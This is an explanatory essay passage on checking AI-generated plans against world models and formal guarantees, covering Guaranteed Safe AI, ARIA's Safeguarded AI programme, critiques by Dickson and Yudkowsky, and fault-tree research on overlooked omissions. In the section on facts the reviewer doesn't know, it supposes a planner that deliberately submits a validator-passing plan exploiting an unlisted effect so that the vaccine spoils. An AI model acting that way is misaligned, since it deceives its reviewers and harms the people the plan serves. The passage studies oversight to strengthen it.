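An automatic check also saves time. If a reviewer has an hour for a plan with 60 steps, spending a minute checking each step by hand would use the whole hour. A validator leaves nearly all of it for checking whether the model is right. Ammann expects this to become the main human task as AI systems produce more proofs, because the things people have to take on trust will be concentrated in the specifications and assumptions. The saved time doesn't help if the reviewer stops once the plan is reported valid.

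### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use "Guaranteed Safe AI" for a family of designs with three parts. A *world model* describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification, or puts a bound on the probability that it doesn't. These correspond to the action model, the goal and the validator in planning, except that the specification is more about avoiding harm than finishing a task.

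The guarantee is explicitly relative to the world model. The definition also requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, where possible by allowing for more than could really happen. This is the completeness assumption again, stated as a condition that developers have to meet, and the verifier can't check whether they have met it.

Dalrymple and colleagues treat the quality of a world model as a matter of degree. They rank six approaches by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

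| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by seeing whether it gives enough weight to particular models that humans have made |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, which human experts have fully audited |
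| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

One system can combine several levels, such as a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. The scale is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't measure what a particular model leaves out. Experts could audit a causal model of the vaccine delivery line by line and still not think of the gate. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect account of physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physics alone.

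They offer a simple formula for doubts about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a plan of $n$ steps is provably safe in the model, then it is safe in the world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Someone still has to justify $\varepsilon$ with evidence from outside the proof. A record of ordinary deliveries might give a good estimate for ordinary plans, but the estimate would be too low for a planner whose search tends to find the model's mistakes.

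The approach suits places where engineers know or control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues mention models written by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. They say it may be impossible to write an accurate enough model by hand for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, so a machine would have to learn or generate it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research aim, and describes sound simplifications of physical laws as still hard to construct.

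Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complex. One is that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could make complicated plans that work reliably, which would mean that accurate enough models are possible. This seems right, but it shows only that *something* could have such a model. The reviewer also needs the model, in a form they can read.

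Another reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage over an approach that leaves them implicit in training data, but it covers only the assumptions that somebody has written into the model. The vaccine model contains no line about gates for anyone to question.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme to develop these ideas. Dalrymple founded the programme, and Ammann now directs it. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in the physical economy while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs against mathematical guarantees.

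In an interview with ARIA (2025), the programme's leadership explained that it had since stopped choosing a team to develop specialised machine learning, because it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon anyway. Under Ammann's thesis of May 2026, the £18 million set aside for that work goes to tools for modelling and verification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes, and shifted its main focus to cybersecurity.

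A funding call that opened on 4 September 2026 asks for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. According to ARIA, teams must state the assumptions behind their proofs and the kinds of attack they considered. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. The attackers are the most interesting part for plan validation because they can look for routes into a system that the stated assumptions don't mention.

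ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, and Ammann adds that an international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The change therefore does not prove that modelling the physical world had failed, but it does mean that the programme will produce less evidence than its founders intended about whether such modelling works.

Some of the earlier projects continue. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains before modelling those chains. The interviewees have probably run into obstacles, such as locked gates, that a model could otherwise leave out.

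Ammann suggests that verification in epidemiology and similar sciences may have to shift from checking correctness to checking consistency. A program could then confirm that the parts of a disease model agree with one another, but not that people will behave as the model predicts. In 1985, Brian Cantwell Smith wanted computer scientists to describe all their proofs in much the same way.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

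Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that adequate models of the physical world don't exist and won't arrive soon enough to help with the most serious AI risks. He points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

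Biology looks much harder. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell with two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. Dickson thinks predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. A modeller would also need detailed measurements of that body to start from. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, similarly complains that far too much of human biology is still unknown.

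Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a guarantee doesn't need precise predictions. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be useful, provided it's right. Formal-methods researchers call a model a *sound overapproximation* if it allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps some things that can't. Ammann suggests showing that a virus can't infect people by checking whether any of its proteins could get it through the outer membrane of a human cell. The check would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body.

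This answers Dickson's claim about precision. The test still needs a complete list, because it is sound only if it includes every protein and every way into a cell. It also covers only infection, not harm in general, and Dickson notes that somebody might insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

Several replies say that Dickson criticises a more ambitious proposal than the one actually made. Agustín Martinez Suñe points out that Guaranteed Safe AI can put a limit on the probability of harm without having to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's authors, says he never proposed a machine that works out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else.

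Proving that a machine makes only sequences on an approved list is much easier than proving that those sequences are harmless, because engineers can design the machine. The board has to judge the biology, and its members might still approve a harmful sequence. The proof would then guarantee only that the machine sticks to a faulty list.

Omohundro defends the general strategy in the same way, arguing that nobody has to verify every possible system because engineers can design systems that are easy to verify. A programmer who replied to him agreed that this works for protecting a program from the outside world. Engineers can prove, for instance, that a robot's software never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the programmer doubted that it works for protecting the outside world from the program. An ordinary series of requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database,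 and proving that this never happens would require a description of every system the program might reach.

People disagree here because they have different environments in mind. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on individual people's actions unless the differences between people average out. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well and where small disturbances don't lead to very different results. Dickson expects formal verification to keep improving self-driving cars and drones.

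One reader of Ammann's reply, who had attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, complained that supporters cite well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible and more dangerous ones to argue that it is important. He also doubted that anyone could find overapproximations that are both sound and informative. He is probably too pessimistic about power grids, but supporters do need to show that overapproximations can have both properties in the domains they say matter most.

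Monitoring a system during operation has a purpose even when people believe they have a guarantee. The guarantee depends on assumptions, and a monitor tests some of them, as ModelPlex does for the water tank. The same reader was therefore too quick to think that monitoring would be pointless in that case.

### Separating proposals from assessments

Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* describes an "open agency", in which some AI components propose plans, others assess them and people guide the process. Drexler prefers this to the single powerful agent imagined in many discussions of AI risk, which forms plans internally and carries them out. In an open agency, the component that makes a plan has to output it, so other components can read it and, with some caveats, so can people.

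A reviewer is much better off with a written plan than with a hidden one, but a readable action can still have an unlisted effect. A reviewer can understand "drive to the clinic" without knowing that it cuts the power to the cooling unit. In Drexler's comparison, the plans are readable as *actions*, so a reviewer can see what the robot will do but not necessarily what will happen as a result.

As with a second action model, separating the proposer from the assessor helps most when the assessor has evidence that the proposer lacks, such as maintenance records or a camera on the road. An open agency could work in many kinds of environments, but how much it protects depends on how well the assessors know the environment, and separating the jobs doesn't give them that knowledge.

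### Plans that use facts the reviewer doesn't know

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, takes the least hopeful position. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people can't tell from inspecting the output of a much more capable AI system whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences play out in a world that people only partly understand. His example is someone in the thirteenth century who receives the design of an air conditioner. They could look at every part and still not know why cold air comes out, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody had discovered yet.

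A strict validator would reject the air conditioner plan. If the reviewer's model contains nothing about compressing gases, no listed effect makes the air cold, so the plan doesn't reach its goal in the model. The reviewer loses a good plan but isn't harmed.

The dangerous case is a plan that reaches its goal through effects listed in the model and does something else through unlisted ones. Suppose a planner wants the vaccine to spoil and knows that driving cuts the power to the crate. It can submit the usual three actions, and in the reviewer's model every step is valid and the crate arrives at the clinic cold.

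Ammann offers a partial defence against a planner that hides something in its choice of plan. The reviewer can demand a proof that the proposed plan is the *only* acceptable one. The planner can then only submit that plan or decline, which gives it at most one bit of influence, whereas a free choice among eight acceptable plans would give it three bits. This would be a strong restriction where such proofs are possible. It limits how well a planner can exploit an omission in the model by choosing among plans, but it doesn't help when the only valid plan is itself harmful. In the bare vaccine model, load, drive and unload is the only valid plan, so it would pass the test and the vaccine would still arrive warm.

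Yudkowsky also argues that any plan powerful enough to protect the world from dangerous AI would have to use knowledge that its reviewers lack, since otherwise people could have made the plan themselves. This overlooks that a plan can be hard to find for two reasons. It may depend on an unknown fact about the world, or it may use only familiar facts but combine them in a way that would take people centuries to find. A timetable for 10,000 delivery vans could be the second kind of plan, and the argument for reassurance is strongest for plans of that kind.

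So Yudkowsky's argument is stronger in some environments than in others. He allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at noughts and crosses, where the rules are simple and complete. He expects people to be most vulnerable in domains they understand poorly, and his main example is the human mind. A reviewer therefore has much more reason to share his concern about a plan to change what millions of people believe than about the delivery timetable, where the reviewer should worry mostly about roads and vans.

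### Do people notice what is missing?

If people reliably noticed omissions, a low-effort check followed by a careful reading would be quite reassuring. The best-known evidence on whether they do comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. The study's tree was for a car that won't start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, plus one for all other problems. People estimated how often each branch would be to blame.

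Some people received a pruned tree with several major branches missing. They should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". People who saw the full tree gave that branch about 8%. Judging by their answers, it should have risen to about 47% in one pruned version, but it reached only about 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

*Fault Trees* also reports that adding more detail to the tree had only small effects on people's judgements, but that showing one branch as two made the problem it represented seem more important. A model with three kinds of tyre failure and no gate might therefore lead a reviewer to worry more about the tyres.

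The tree in these experiments had an "all other problems" line, which reminded people that other problems might exist. An action model has no such line, so somebody reading a validator's output doesn't have that advantage. However, the people in the experiments were estimating percentages from a diagram, and a reviewer who can visit the road might do better.

Later researchers replicated the effect and argued about its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations by varying how believable the story behind the tree was and by having people generate possible causes themselves. Each explanation suggests a different remedy for a reviewer:

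- *Availability* means that the missing causes don't come to mind, in which case a list of past failures should help.
- *Ambiguity* means that people aren't sure where a cause belongs and may count it under one of the remaining branches. They would then be less blind to omissions than the percentages suggest, and clearer categories would help.
- *Credibility* means that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. A reviewer might trust a modeller in the same way, and an explicit warning that the model is incomplete could help.

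Prompts are another possible remedy. In a *premortem*, a method popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tried this with students assessing a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than ordinary ways of criticising it did. This may help if people tend to be overconfident, but they can lose confidence without finding the omission that matters. A reviewer could lose faith in the vaccine plan because of the tyres and never think about the gate.

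AI systems may turn out to be good at finding hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples, and Ammann's programme calls for tools that show these to people. A language model's training text describes far more locked gates than any one reviewer has seen, but a reviewer can go and check whether the gate in this plan is locked.

No published experiment seems to have given people or AI systems a validated plan and counted the missing preconditions they found. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could delete some preconditions from working models and show the resulting plans to reviewers, with or without the word "valid" at the top. Comparing how many deleted preconditions reviewers found and how many false alarms they raised, with and without the label, would show whether it makes them less careful.

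### A warehouse and a vaccination campaign

Engineers can build a warehouse to fit its action model. They put up a fence to keep people out while the robots are running, use barcoded crates of a single size, level the floor, and always keep the lights on. If, in the model, a robot can carry any crate along any lane, the engineers make that true by rejecting crates that are too heavy and keeping the lanes clear.

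Here the completeness assumption holds partly because the staff enforce it. They can't list everything that might block a lane, but they can keep nearly all of it outside the fence. When something unexpected happens, a robot can usually stop without making matters worse, and the engineers can change either the model or the building. Each day's work is much like the last, so a record of successful plans is also some evidence that future plans will succeed.

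Now suppose the clinic has its cold vaccine and invites 1,000 people to come for an injection. The campaign succeeds if at least 800 come. A planner can schedule the letters, the nurses and the doses, and a validator can confirm that no nurse is booked in two rooms at once. But whether 800 people come depends on what they think of the letter, the clinic and one another.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. If each person in the model can either come or stay at home, nobody might come, so no campaign can guarantee 800 injections. If the modeller assumes that at least 800 people will come, every properly staffed campaign passes, but only because the conclusion was assumed.

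Ammann's exception for differences that average out can help. If each of 1,000 people invited comes with probability 0.85, independently of the others, the clinic should expect 850 people, give or take about 11, and is almost certain to get 800. But suppose there is a 10% chance of a rumour, perhaps started by the letter, that the vaccine is unsafe. If the rumour spread, it would lower everyone's probability to 0.5 and the clinic would expect only 500 people, so the campaign's overall chance of success drops to about 90%. Inviting 10,000 people instead, with a target of 8,000, wouldn't help, because the rumour would affect all of them.

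Some useful guarantees hold whatever the public does. If a nurse checks a temperature indicator before each injection and discards any dose that has been warm, nobody receives a spoiled dose, no matter how many people come or what they believe. This requires reliable indicators and nurses who follow the rule, both of which the clinic can test. The reviewer can therefore have a fairly strong guarantee about what the clinic does to people who come in, even though the prediction of how many will come is weak.

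Besides a valid plan, a reviewer would need different evidence in the two cases.

| What the reviewer has to know | Warehouse | Vaccination campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model fit the place? | A recent inspection, and a record of changes to the building, crates and robots | Results from similar campaigns, including ones that failed, and reasons to think these people are similar |
| Do the actions work as described? | Physical tests of each action, including with awkward crates | A trial of the letter and the booking system with some of the people invited |
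| Who might know what is missing? | Floor staff and maintenance engineers | Local doctors and nurses, and people who have refused earlier invitations |
| What would reveal a mistake? | Sensors that don't share the robots' assumptions | Daily attendance, reasons for staying away, and effects outside the goal, such as fewer visits for other vaccines |
| What happens after a mistake? | The robots stop and staff clear the lane | Somebody has authority to pause the letters at a threshold set beforehand, and a plan for answering rumours |

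The warehouse reviewer can collect most of this once and update it when something changes. After that, the reviewer can place a good deal of trust in a quick check, as long as the robots stay inside the fence and the planner proposes the kinds of action that the staff have tested. The reviewer should not extend that trust to a plan that sends a robot out to the car park.

The campaign's reviewer could sensibly start by sending the letter to one street and comparing it with another, since this limits the harm and tests the letter on real people. But the trial also changes what it is supposed to measure. While a robot that fails to pick up a crate can try again under nearly the same conditions, people who receive a badly worded letter remember it and tell their neighbours, so the clinic's next letter will reach people already affected by the first.
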